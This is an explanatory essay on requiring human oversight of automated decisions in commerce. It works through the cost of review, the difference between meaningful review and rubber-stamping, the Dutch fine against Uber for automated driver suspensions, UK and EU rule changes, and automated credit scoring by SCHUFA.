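# Requiring human oversight of AI in commerce without losing the gains of automation

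## What human oversight means and why it slows automated commerce

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let a person monitor, correct, reverse or stop an automated system. In commerce, these systems decide such things as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, whether to pay an insurance claim and when to close a seller's account. A decision counts as automated when software produces it, even if an employee then confirms it. Firms automate because software can handle one more case in seconds at almost no cost. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have responded with rules that keep a person in a position to intervene. The cost of those rules depends mostly on where in the process the person is involved and how often they have to act.

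Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight must be deliberate, a firm has to assign people to the job and train them. An employee who might happen to notice a bad refusal doesn't count as an overseer. The definition also implies that firms should judge oversight by whether harms become rarer or milder, which is a much harder test to meet than whether somebody was present.

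### One loan refusal

A woman applies online for a loan of $8,000. Software fetches her credit file, estimates her chance of default, compares it with a cut-off and sends her a refusal before she has closed the page. No employee of the lender has looked at her application. Lenders already use this kind of automation. The American lending platform Upstart stated in May 2026 that more than 90 percent of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart.

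A person could still have been involved at several points. Months earlier, someone at the lender chose the cut-off and the data used in the estimate. That night, the lender could have held the refusal until a loan officer confirmed it. An analyst could have been watching the refusal rate on a dashboard, ready to suspend the software if the rate jumped. The next morning, the applicant could complain, and an employee could reopen her file.

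The loan officer who must confirm is a *human in the loop*, someone who has to act before each decision takes effect. The analyst is a *human on the loop*, someone who monitors the system while it acts by itself and can intervene. The employee who reopens the file performs *review on request*, which happens only after the affected party asks.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" differ in their causal role. A human in the loop is constitutive, or a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, or a "switch", because the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them.

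On a well-known scale of automation levels, requiring approval and allowing a veto are only one step apart, so the difference is easy to miss. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. This difference matters a great deal to a lender. Suppose one lender's refusals wait for an officer's click, and another's go out after ten minutes unless an officer stops them. The two officers may look at identical screens, but only the second lender keeps issuing refusals after they go home for the night.

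Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. Someone may watch in real time, or read the logs every week and adjust the system for future cases. Or someone may set limits beforehand and revise them based on how the system behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. The lender's choice of cut-off counts as anticipatory oversight only if someone revisits it; otherwise it is just part of the system's design.

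Review on request fits this scheme less neatly. The refusal has already taken effect, so the employee is too late to prevent it, but they can still change that decision and not only future ones. One solution is to treat the complaint as the start of a separate process, in which the employee is a gate because no answer can go out without them. The lender then runs a fast process without a gate for everybody and a slow one with a gate for people who object.

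The meaning of "in the loop" varies, which matters when reading the legal literature. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) apply the term to anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people who can only intervene. They deliberately leave effectiveness out of the definition, because laws so often put people into loops where they can achieve nothing. They also think the phrase is misleading, because people choose the training data, frame the question and act on the answer. In their example, a lift has a human in the loop if the task includes the passenger's choice of floor, but not if the task is only moving the car between floors.

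The narrower usage is more useful for measuring delay, because only a gate holds up every case. Under that usage, an officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal without examining any of them is in the loop. But the officer is not an overseer by Baum and Laux's definition, which requires the preparation and the position to reduce risk substantially. A well-staffed switch may protect applicants better than this kind of rubber-stamping.

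### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who put a person into a process rarely say what that person is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues found nine possible roles, which can overlap. The loan example illustrates each one.

| Job | What it could mean at the lender |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Noticing that the credit file belongs to a namesake, that a gap in income was parental leave, or that the software marks down a whole neighbourhood |
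| Resilience | Halting or taking over lending when a data feed fails |
| Justificatory | Giving the applicant reasons that she can answer |
| Dignitary | Making sure that a person has considered her as a person |
| Accountability | Answering for the refusal |
| Stand-in | Showing that the lender has "done something" about automation |
| Friction | Slowing the process, so that a faulty model does less damage |
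| Warm body | Keeping a loan officer in work |
| Interface | Entering her details and explaining the result |

These jobs call for different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies the result needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who absorbs liability needs only to be present. A lender can therefore fill one of these jobs well and another badly, and a statute that requires only "human involvement" gives no way to tell which. Crootof and colleagues also warn that a stated motive can conceal another, since a profession that wants to protect its members' employment will usually argue that it catches errors.

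Human review does sometimes catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and the system took money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not answer its questionnaires. A later audit found that 93 percent of the purely automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to the reviewers, and a 44 percent error rate is still too high to recommend the process. Crootof and colleagues draw the general lesson that combining a person and a machine creates problems that neither has alone. Regulators tend to overlook these problems when they list what humans and machines each do better and add a human to cover the machine's weaknesses.

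### Transparency, accountability and oversight

Scholars usually recommend human oversight together with transparency and accountability, and the three depend closely on one another. Transparency means that the people affected by a decision, and the people reviewing it, can find out that software made it and on what grounds. Accountability means that an identifiable firm or person has to justify the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

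A reviewer who sees only that a refused application scored 540 against a cut-off of 580 can confirm only that the score is below the cut-off. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, points out that firms and their reviewers may be unable to understand how the system works, or even to obtain information about it, and then they cannot explain the decision to the applicant either. Without an explanation, the applicant has little to contest, and will probably not think of asking for a person to review the decision if nobody has told her that software was involved.

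A reviewer without authority may hear the applicant out and agree with her, then find that he cannot change the computer's result. It would make no sense to hold him answerable for the refusal. Whoever set the cut-off has to answer for it, but the applicant has no way of reaching that person.

Oversight can also undermine transparency. European data protection law requires firms to make special disclosures about decisions they make by solely automated means. Levitina describes how a firm might add a human step, treat the decision as no longer solely automated, and therefore stop telling people about the software. Outsiders would then find it nearly impossible to discover that the human step was only a formality. She proposes extending accountability to the reviewers. Firms should set standards for reviewers' competence, examine their performance, and include both in the impact assessments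 that the law already requires for the software. This seems right, though it makes oversight more expensive.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions are all met.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference. A loan officer has it if the lender acts on her reversals. A button that the lender's other systems ignore is only a "pseudo-option".
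- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies to see a risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a monitoring job so dull that an ordinary mind wanders off.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight.

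According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so human oversight is effective when the overseer meets these conditions and has fitting intentions. They allow for degrees and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. This is reasonable as philosophy, but a compliance manager can't use it to determine whether three minutes per file is enough.

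Laws and official guidance more often use the term *meaningful review*, which means review by someone with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. Unlike the four conditions, this definition omits the reviewer's intentions. A lender can distort those intentions without breaking any rule. It can pay officers by the number of files they close, or give an officer both a sales target and a duty to catch unfair refusals. It can also require a written report after every reversal but none after a confirmation. Sterz and colleagues expect that a reviewer who fears having no good explanation may then stop reversing decisions. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance among the obstacles to oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes reversals less likely.

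Good design can reduce some of these problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions when their jobs are adequately designed, though no designer can guarantee this. In work psychology, adequate design means that the work is varied and satisfying and gives people feedback on results. Sterz and colleagues also suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person should see, so that each case gets more attention.

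### The nearest person takes the blame

When the conditions for effective oversight are not met, a named reviewer is still in place. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

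One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off backup pumps because they believed too much water was flowing into the system, when it was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with a filter. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects that the public story left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

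In commerce, a loan officer who spends three minutes on each file could confirm 140 refusals in a seven-hour day. If the software is later found to have treated a group of applicants unlawfully, each file will carry her initials but not the names of the people who chose the data, the cut-off and the quota. Elish's evidence comes from dramatic accidents and their press coverage. Small refusals rarely make the news, so in commerce the blame would probably shift to the officer through a legal defence that a person made the decision.

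The four conditions test that defence. An officer who lacked the power, knowledge or attention to decide otherwise was not responsible, whatever the file shows. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar position from computer science. It classifies how human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the failures are often outside the human's control, and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility in a way that avoids "scapegoating". Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, is more suspicious of oversight rules. He argues that firms use them as a management tool to trade off compliance, efficiency and liability, and that the trade-off depends on whether the law treats the person as final decision-maker, system operator or one input in a supply chain. He also reads the experiments as consistently showing that human oversight does not improve performance,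 whereas Sterz and colleagues call the results mixed and cite studies in which operators found the machine's errors.

### What three minutes cost

Suppose that a large lender or platform makes 100,000 decisions a day and that a proper review of each takes three minutes. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 714 people working seven hours each, not counting the extra staff needed to cover holidays and training. At ten minutes per decision, full review would take nearly 2,400 people. If the firm sends only 2 percent of the decisions to a person, at three minutes each, the work falls to 100 hours a day and about 14 reviewers.

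*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts the limit in general form. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time that one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C.

If the firm in the example hires 100 reviewers, C is 700 hours, but reviewing every case properly takes 5,000. The firm can review 14 percent of the cases properly or spend about 25 seconds on each one. Either way, it is less likely to catch an error. Training and hiring raise C slowly, while the number of automated decisions can grow much faster. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that oversight becomes nominal once a firm persistently exceeds the limit.

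The share of cases that needs review also depends on the software, and a buyer cannot judge it from accuracy figures alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. Those systems did not process loans, but at 100,000 three-minute cases a day, that difference would require almost 70 more reviewers.

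Wages are the most visible cost. If a reviewer costs the firm $30 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1.50. Full review then costs $150,000 a day, and 2 percent review costs $3,000. The $1.50 is negligible on an $8,000 loan but may exceed the firm's entire margin on a dispute over a $4 delivery fee. This is one reason a rule that suits lending can be unreasonable elsewhere.

How much delay oversight causes depends on where the reviewer sits in the process. If a person must approve every decision, every applicant waits. When applications arrive evenly around the clock and the reviewers work a single seven-hour shift, about 71 percent arrive when no reviewer is working. Night shifts would shorten the wait, but no amount of hiring can bring it below the three minutes the review itself takes, and a card payment at a shop till cannot wait that long. A human on the loop, who monitors the system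 and can step in, causes no delay until they intervene. With review on request, only people who object to an adverse outcome wait for a reviewer, so the firm keeps its speed. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, acknowledge that human review can cause delays and recommend matching the form of oversight to the risk. For detecting financial fraud they favour monitoring, which need not slow operations. Delay can also be the purpose of requiring oversight. Crootof and colleagues mention high-frequency trading, where requiring people to approve individual trades would reduce the advantage of speed.

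Inconsistency is harder to see because it doesn't appear on an invoice. Software with a fixed cut-off gives two applicants with identical files the same answer, but two of the 714 reviewers may not, because one is stricter, or more tired, or has just dealt with a fraudster. Crootof and colleagues caution that if people routinely tailor results case by case, the firm loses much of the efficiency of automation and the fairness of treating like cases alike, as well as accuracy when the reviewer is the one who errs. Time pressure makes this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that hurried review becomes more lenient and less reliable.

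A model can be consistently wrong. If it misreads parental leave as unemployment, it will do so for every parent who applies, and a reviewer who corrects one file makes the lender's decisions more accurate but less consistent. To find out whether reviewers' changes correct errors or reflect differences between reviewers, a firm can send some files to two reviewers who do not see each other's answers. If they disagree on one file in ten, and the firm reviews 2,000 cases a day, the outcome of about 200 depends on which reviewer handles the file.

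## Uber's automatic driver suspensions and Europe's limit on solely automated decisions

The main European limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The article covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority relied on Article 22 when it fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers. Three years earlier, an Amsterdam court had applied the same article to four Uber drivers. Employees had supposedly reviewed their cases, but three of the drivers won.

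### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies when a firm makes a decision about an individual based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Terminating a driver's contract has legal effects. A one-week suspension doesn't end the contract, but losing a week's income can be significant enough. A fixed rule that locks every account with an average rating below 4.5 stars would count as automated processing, just as a machine-learning model would. The word "decision" can also cover a step before the final refusal, and the Court of Justice of the EU has held that it covers some credit scores.

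Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reports that European regulators and an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, interpret the article as a general prohibition on such decisions. On that reading, a firm breaks the law by making the decision, even if the driver doesn't object. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could also suggest that it protects only those who object.

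The limit has three exceptions. A firm may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including health and ethnic origin.

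European regulators read the contract exception narrowly. They do not accept that an automated decision was necessary if the firm could have achieved the same goal by a less intrusive method. A ride-hailing platform can plausibly argue that it has to remove fraudulent drivers to run its service, but it would find it much harder to show that no employee could have reviewed their cases first.

A firm that fits none of the exceptions cannot make its automated decisions lawful by offering human review on request, because by the time anyone reviews a decision, the software has already made it in the prohibited way. The firm has to involve a person before the decision is made, and that person has to do more than approve the software's output.

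### How software suspended drivers

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of Uber drivers. The drivers numbered 171, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The drivers also complained about the information Uber gave them and about transfers of their data outside the EU. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million over both.

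The decision on suspensions concerns incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts when it detected signs of fraud. Toby Sterling's Reuters article *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the examples of taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The software also blocked drivers whose customer ratings were too low, and the authority found that it removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low.

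The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, so the Dutch authority did not have to assess the work of any human reviewers. It found that Uber had breached Article 22. It also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Article 13 requires a firm to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences.

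Uber disputes part of this account. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent removals, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after a human review. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber added that drivers now have human reviews and can appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed the fine, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final judicial decision.

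The two sides disagree about the facts of the permanent removals, and Uber's records should help to settle that dispute. The brief suspensions also raise the legal question of whether they affect drivers significantly. A driver locked out for two hours on a quiet day loses very little, but a week's suspension may leave a driver unable to pay the rent. If a court decided that short suspensions do not have a significant effect, part of the fraud case could fail, but the findings about permanent removals would still depend on their own evidence.

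The size of the fine reflects Uber's turnover. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for these breaches. The marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is about 1.85 percent of turnover and 46 percent of the maximum. According to PPC Land, the authority's summary does not split the fine between the two breaches. The final amount may be lower. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

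### The Amsterdam ruling on human reviewers

Suspected fraud could also lead to a second stage, which did involve employees. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then decided whether to end the driver's contract. According to *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, internal protocols required the employees to analyse facts besides the software's output.

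Four drivers asked Uber for information about its decisions to deactivate their accounts permanently. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to information about automated decisions, but the court held that this right covers only the solely automated decisions described in Article 22. It therefore had to establish what the risk team had contributed to the decisions. On 4 April 2023, the court ruled for three of the drivers.

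Several pieces of evidence counted against Uber. Its privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as automated decision-making. Uber accused the three drivers of fraud in messages that mentioned no specific conduct, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted them or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the review team in Kraków had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding. As Biber recounts, the court was not persuaded that the human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

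The remaining driver lost because the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account.

The ruling went against Uber because it could not show what difference the employees in Kraków had made, though they may have read each file carefully. A firm in its position therefore needs records of what reviewers examined and how often they disagreed with the software. An interview is better evidence of human review than the location of the office, since it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. But one employee can conduct an interview with their mind already made up, and another can clear a driver from the route data without speaking to them at all.

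Under the court's approach, the interviewed driver also lost the right to information about the software that had flagged him, because a person had taken part in the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), objects that an algorithm can play a crucial role even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information although the decision was not solely automated. His objection seems right. Levitina warns about firms that add a human step to avoid disclosure, but drivers lose the same information when the step is genuine.

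The three successful drivers were entitled to learn which factors the software had considered and how much weight they carried in aggregate. Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some details but not everything.

Two of the drivers were still waiting six months later. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had sent more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the profiling, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, which supported the case. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. Uber maintained that human teams had reviewed the decisions and that the accounts had been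 flagged in "very specific circumstances", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

### What makes intervention meaningful

Under the general test in the European guidelines on Article 22, as Metikoš summarises it, human intervention must not be merely symbolic, and the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In March 2025 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on more detailed guidance. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case warrants it.

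A manager can give reviewers authority by writing it into their job description, but showing that they use it is harder. If two employees confirm 5,000 fraud accusations and reverse none, their override rate of zero could mean either that the software is extremely accurate or that the employees are not really deciding. A firm would have to re-examine a sample of the confirmed cases independently to find out which.

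Someone reviewing a driver's low ratings needs the right information as well as competence and authority. A reviewer who sees only the driver's average and the cut-off can do no more than the loan reviewer who sees only a credit score. To reach a different result, she would need to see the individual ratings and comments and be allowed to disregard some of them. Passengers may have marked the driver down for a high fare that Uber set, or for his accent. If company policy treats the cut-off as final, she has no decision to make, and an interview with the driver would only delay his removal.

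In April 2026 the Dutch authority also opened a consultation on a draft about how firms should explain these decisions, including how far they may invoke trade secrets. Explanations help human reviewers, because a driver who knows that the software counted three detours can point out that a road was closed, and the reviewer can then check that.

### The 126 drivers and the cost of looking first

Uber argued that the fine was disproportionate, partly because few drivers were affected. According to Sterling, Uber said 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud, and it covers only one of the five years in the case. Unless Uber counted temporary deactivations, it also excludes drivers who were suspended for low ratings but later returned to work.

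The pandemic was still suppressing travel in 2021, so that year may also have been unusual. The 171 complainants do not contradict Uber's figure, since they complained about several practices and the dates differ. Neither number counts the people who lost income, and PPC Land reports that the authority has not published a total.

Even if 126 is a fair measure of the rating cases, so small a number weakens Uber's case for automating them. Suppose an employee earning €30 an hour had spent two hours on each driver, reading the ratings and holding an interview. The work would have taken 252 hours, or about seven weeks for one person, and cost €7,560. Uber would also have had to review the drivers whom the employee decided to keep. If there were as many of these as drivers removed, the cost would double to €15,120. These working times are invented, but they would have to be too low by a factor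 of a thousand before the expense mattered to a company with €44.5 billion in turnover.

A delay would also have done little harm in these cases. Ratings fall gradually, so Uber could schedule the interview before the driver reached the cut-off. Passengers might have had a few more unpleasant journeys. Uber would need to act at once on a complaint alleging violence or drunk driving, but an average rating is a poor way to detect either.

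Fraud is harder because a cheating driver can continue during the review. Neither Uber nor the authority has published the number of fraud suspensions, so any estimate of the cost has to assume one. If the software flags 1,000 drivers a week across Europe and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours a week. That would require roughly ten full-time employees and cost about €520,000 a year in wages.

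Uber would also need someone on duty at night, since its drivers work then. Keeping one reviewer available around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time jobs, even if only a few cases arrive. Uber can easily afford this. A delivery start-up with 300 couriers would need the same five people to review cases as quickly, so a requirement of immediate human review favours large platforms.

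The more serious question is who should bear the loss while a driver waits. Let *p* be the share of flagged drivers who are really committing fraud, *D* the daily income of an honest driver, and *F* the daily loss that a fraudulent driver causes. If Uber suspends everyone first, honest drivers lose (1 − *p*) × *D* per flagged driver per day. If it lets everyone work until a person has reviewed the case, passengers and Uber lose *p* × *F*. Suspending first therefore causes the smaller loss only if

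*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*).

If an honest driver earns €150 a day and a dishonest one steals €30 a day through detours, suspending drivers before investigating them is better only if more than five in six flagged drivers are guilty. If the fraud costs €300 a day, perhaps because someone is running fake trips through the account, the threshold falls to one in three. Uber could have estimated *p*, the share of flagged drivers who are guilty, for each of its fraud rules by investigating a sample of the flags. A rule that catches people using fake accounts might justify an immediate block even though a rule about detours does not.

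This calculation treats a euro lost by a driver and a euro lost by Uber as equally bad, which favors Uber. A driver with rent to pay can suffer lasting harm from a loss too small to matter to a large company. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Drivers may cheat more if they know they can keep working during an investigation.

The length of the review does not appear in the inequality because a longer wait increases both losses in proportion. But cutting the wait from two days to two hours reduces the harm by about 96 percent under either policy, so a fast review team is valuable even to a firm that suspends first. Uber could also hold back the disputed part of a fare while the driver keeps working, or repay lost earnings to drivers it clears. Repayment would give the company a reason to improve its fraud rules, because it would then pay for false alarms.

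But Article 22 does not require firms to minimise total losses, and the Dutch authority took a firmer view. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Her position protects honest drivers from losing a day's income to a false alarm. It also means Uber cannot defend an automatic suspension merely by showing that the fraud rule is usually right.

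### The same suspensions under other rules

Since Uber suspended these drivers, the EU has required that people make decisions about platform workers' accounts, while the United Kingdom has loosened its limits on most automated decisions. The European Commission has also proposed relaxing Article 22. The table shows how each rule would apply to a driver whom software suspends for suspicious detours.

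| Rule | Can software suspend the driver by itself? | What the driver must receive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only under one of the three exceptions | Under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention and a chance to respond and contest | In force |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Written reasons, and a reply to a request for review within two weeks | Adopted in 2024; EU states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it |
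| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, unless the decision relies on sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a chance to respond and contest | In force since February 2026 |
| Commission's proposed Article 22 | Yes, if the decision is necessary for the contract | The same safeguards as under the present article | Proposed in November 2025; still a proposal in August 2026 |

The Platform Work Directive is the strictest. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, whether the worker is self-employed or an employee. It makes no exception for contracts or consent. Uber would therefore need a person to approve even a two-hour suspension for suspected fraud, regardless of who would lose more during the wait. It could still use software to detect the detours and put the case at the top of a reviewer's queue.

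The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Sterz and colleagues thought fear would stop reviewers from reversing decisions. The ban on dismissal and discipline addresses the most severe form of that fear, but it does not rule out a bonus for closing cases quickly.

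A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. If a country missed the December deadline, a driver there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company such as Uber, and would have to rely on Article 22 in the meantime.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and a firm assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The regulator's older guidance applied a similar test, based on whether a person reviewed the decision before it took effect and had discretion to alter it. The important change is that a firm may now make a significant decision by software alone if it has a lawful basis for using the data and offers the required safeguards.

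Uber could therefore suspend a driver in London automatically for suspicious detours, and probably remove one for low ratings too, if it informed the driver and offered a real review afterwards. The Dutch authority found that Uber had failed to inform drivers, and that failure would still be a problem. The old restrictions survive in modified form for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone, so a driver locked out by an automated face check has stronger protection.

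British drivers thus depend much more on human reviews that they have to request themselves, but in one survey 37 percent of Dutch respondents were unaware that they could insist on a person stepping in. An honest driver also stays suspended, and loses income, until someone answers the request. A short legal deadline for the review would protect drivers better, but Article 22C does not set a number of hours or days. Ministers can add detail through regulations, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

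The government justified the reform by arguing that the old article was unclear and too restrictive, and so discouraged organisations from automating decisions that would save time and money. It kept tighter limits for decisions using sensitive data because it considered them riskier. Looser rules for other data are reasonable when the decision is whether to refund £10. But a driver can lose their livelihood over customer ratings, which is much more serious, and ratings are not sensitive data. The App Drivers and Couriers Union had opposed an earlier bill with similar aims, and in 2023 its general secretary accused the previous government of "dismantling the few protections workers do have".

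Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the committee describes the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". It found that people often do not know that AI affects them, and that gaps between regulators leave some without redress. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee acknowledges that the government has reduced some risks, especially in national security, but says that it has concentrated on economic growth.

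The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that large developers can pass liability to the firms that use their systems. That criticism applies more to a small lender that buys a scoring tool than to Uber, a large company that was making decisions about its own drivers. A new regulator would help those drivers mainly if it could act quickly, since the French drivers complained in 2020 and the Dutch authority did not decide until 2026.

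The Commission's proposal, part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws called the Digital Omnibus, would change Article 22 less than the British reform does. It would recast the right in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may decide by software alone, and those conditions would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent. However, a firm relying on a contract would no longer have to show that a person could not have made the decision. PPC Land observes that the analysis of Uber's conduct "would have looked different" under this text.

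It is unclear how different the result would be. Uber could argue that it had to suspend suspected fraudsters to perform its contracts with drivers, and having employees available in Kraków would no longer defeat that argument. Uber would still have to show that the suspension itself was necessary, which seems easier for a driver running fake trips than for one whose average rating has slipped from 4.5 to 4.4. It would also have to offer human intervention afterwards. If the Platform Work Directive applied, Uber could not use the new exception to suspend a driver's account, because the directive separately requires a person to make that decision.

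## Automated credit scoring in the European Union

Consumer credit decisions usually involve two companies, unlike the Uber case, in which Uber's own software flagged drivers and Uber closed their accounts. A credit agency estimates how likely an applicant is to pay, and a lender uses the estimate to accept or refuse the application, so each can tell a rejected applicant to ask the other. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) dealt with this problem in December 2023. Since 20 November 2026, a revised directive has also required EU countries to let applicants have a person review the lender's decision. The EU's AI Act will require scoring systems to be designed and run so that people can oversee them, but only from December 2027.

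### A refusal in a few seconds

Germany's largest credit agency is SCHUFA, a private company. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. Opening a current account or signing a mobile phone contract regularly triggers a credit check. SCHUFA sells other companies a *score*, a forecast of how likely a person is to pay, but does not lend money itself. It makes the forecast by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group has.

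Jana, a hypothetical freelance translator in Leipzig, asks an online bank for a loan of €6,000 on the evening of Sunday 29 November 2026. The bank's software gets her score from SCHUFA, combines it with her declared income, applies a cut-off and emails her a refusal. The process takes a few seconds, and no employee of either company looks at her application.

The cut-off depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose. If it earns €300 when a borrower repays and loses €3,600 when one defaults, and *p* is the chance of default, lending is profitable only if

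(1 − *p*) × 300 > *p* × 3,600,

so *p* has to be below about 7.7 percent. People with Jana's score default 14 percent of the time. But her score is low because her SCHUFA file contains an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman of the same name. Without that bill her estimated risk would be 4 percent, and the bank would have lent her the money.

The bank can't tell that the phone bill is someone else's, and SCHUFA doesn't know the bank's cut-off. Jana knows that she has always paid her phone bills, but not that a phone bill is the problem.

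### When the score is itself the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits decisions made solely by software.

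In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU said that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling OQ. The score also affected her significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

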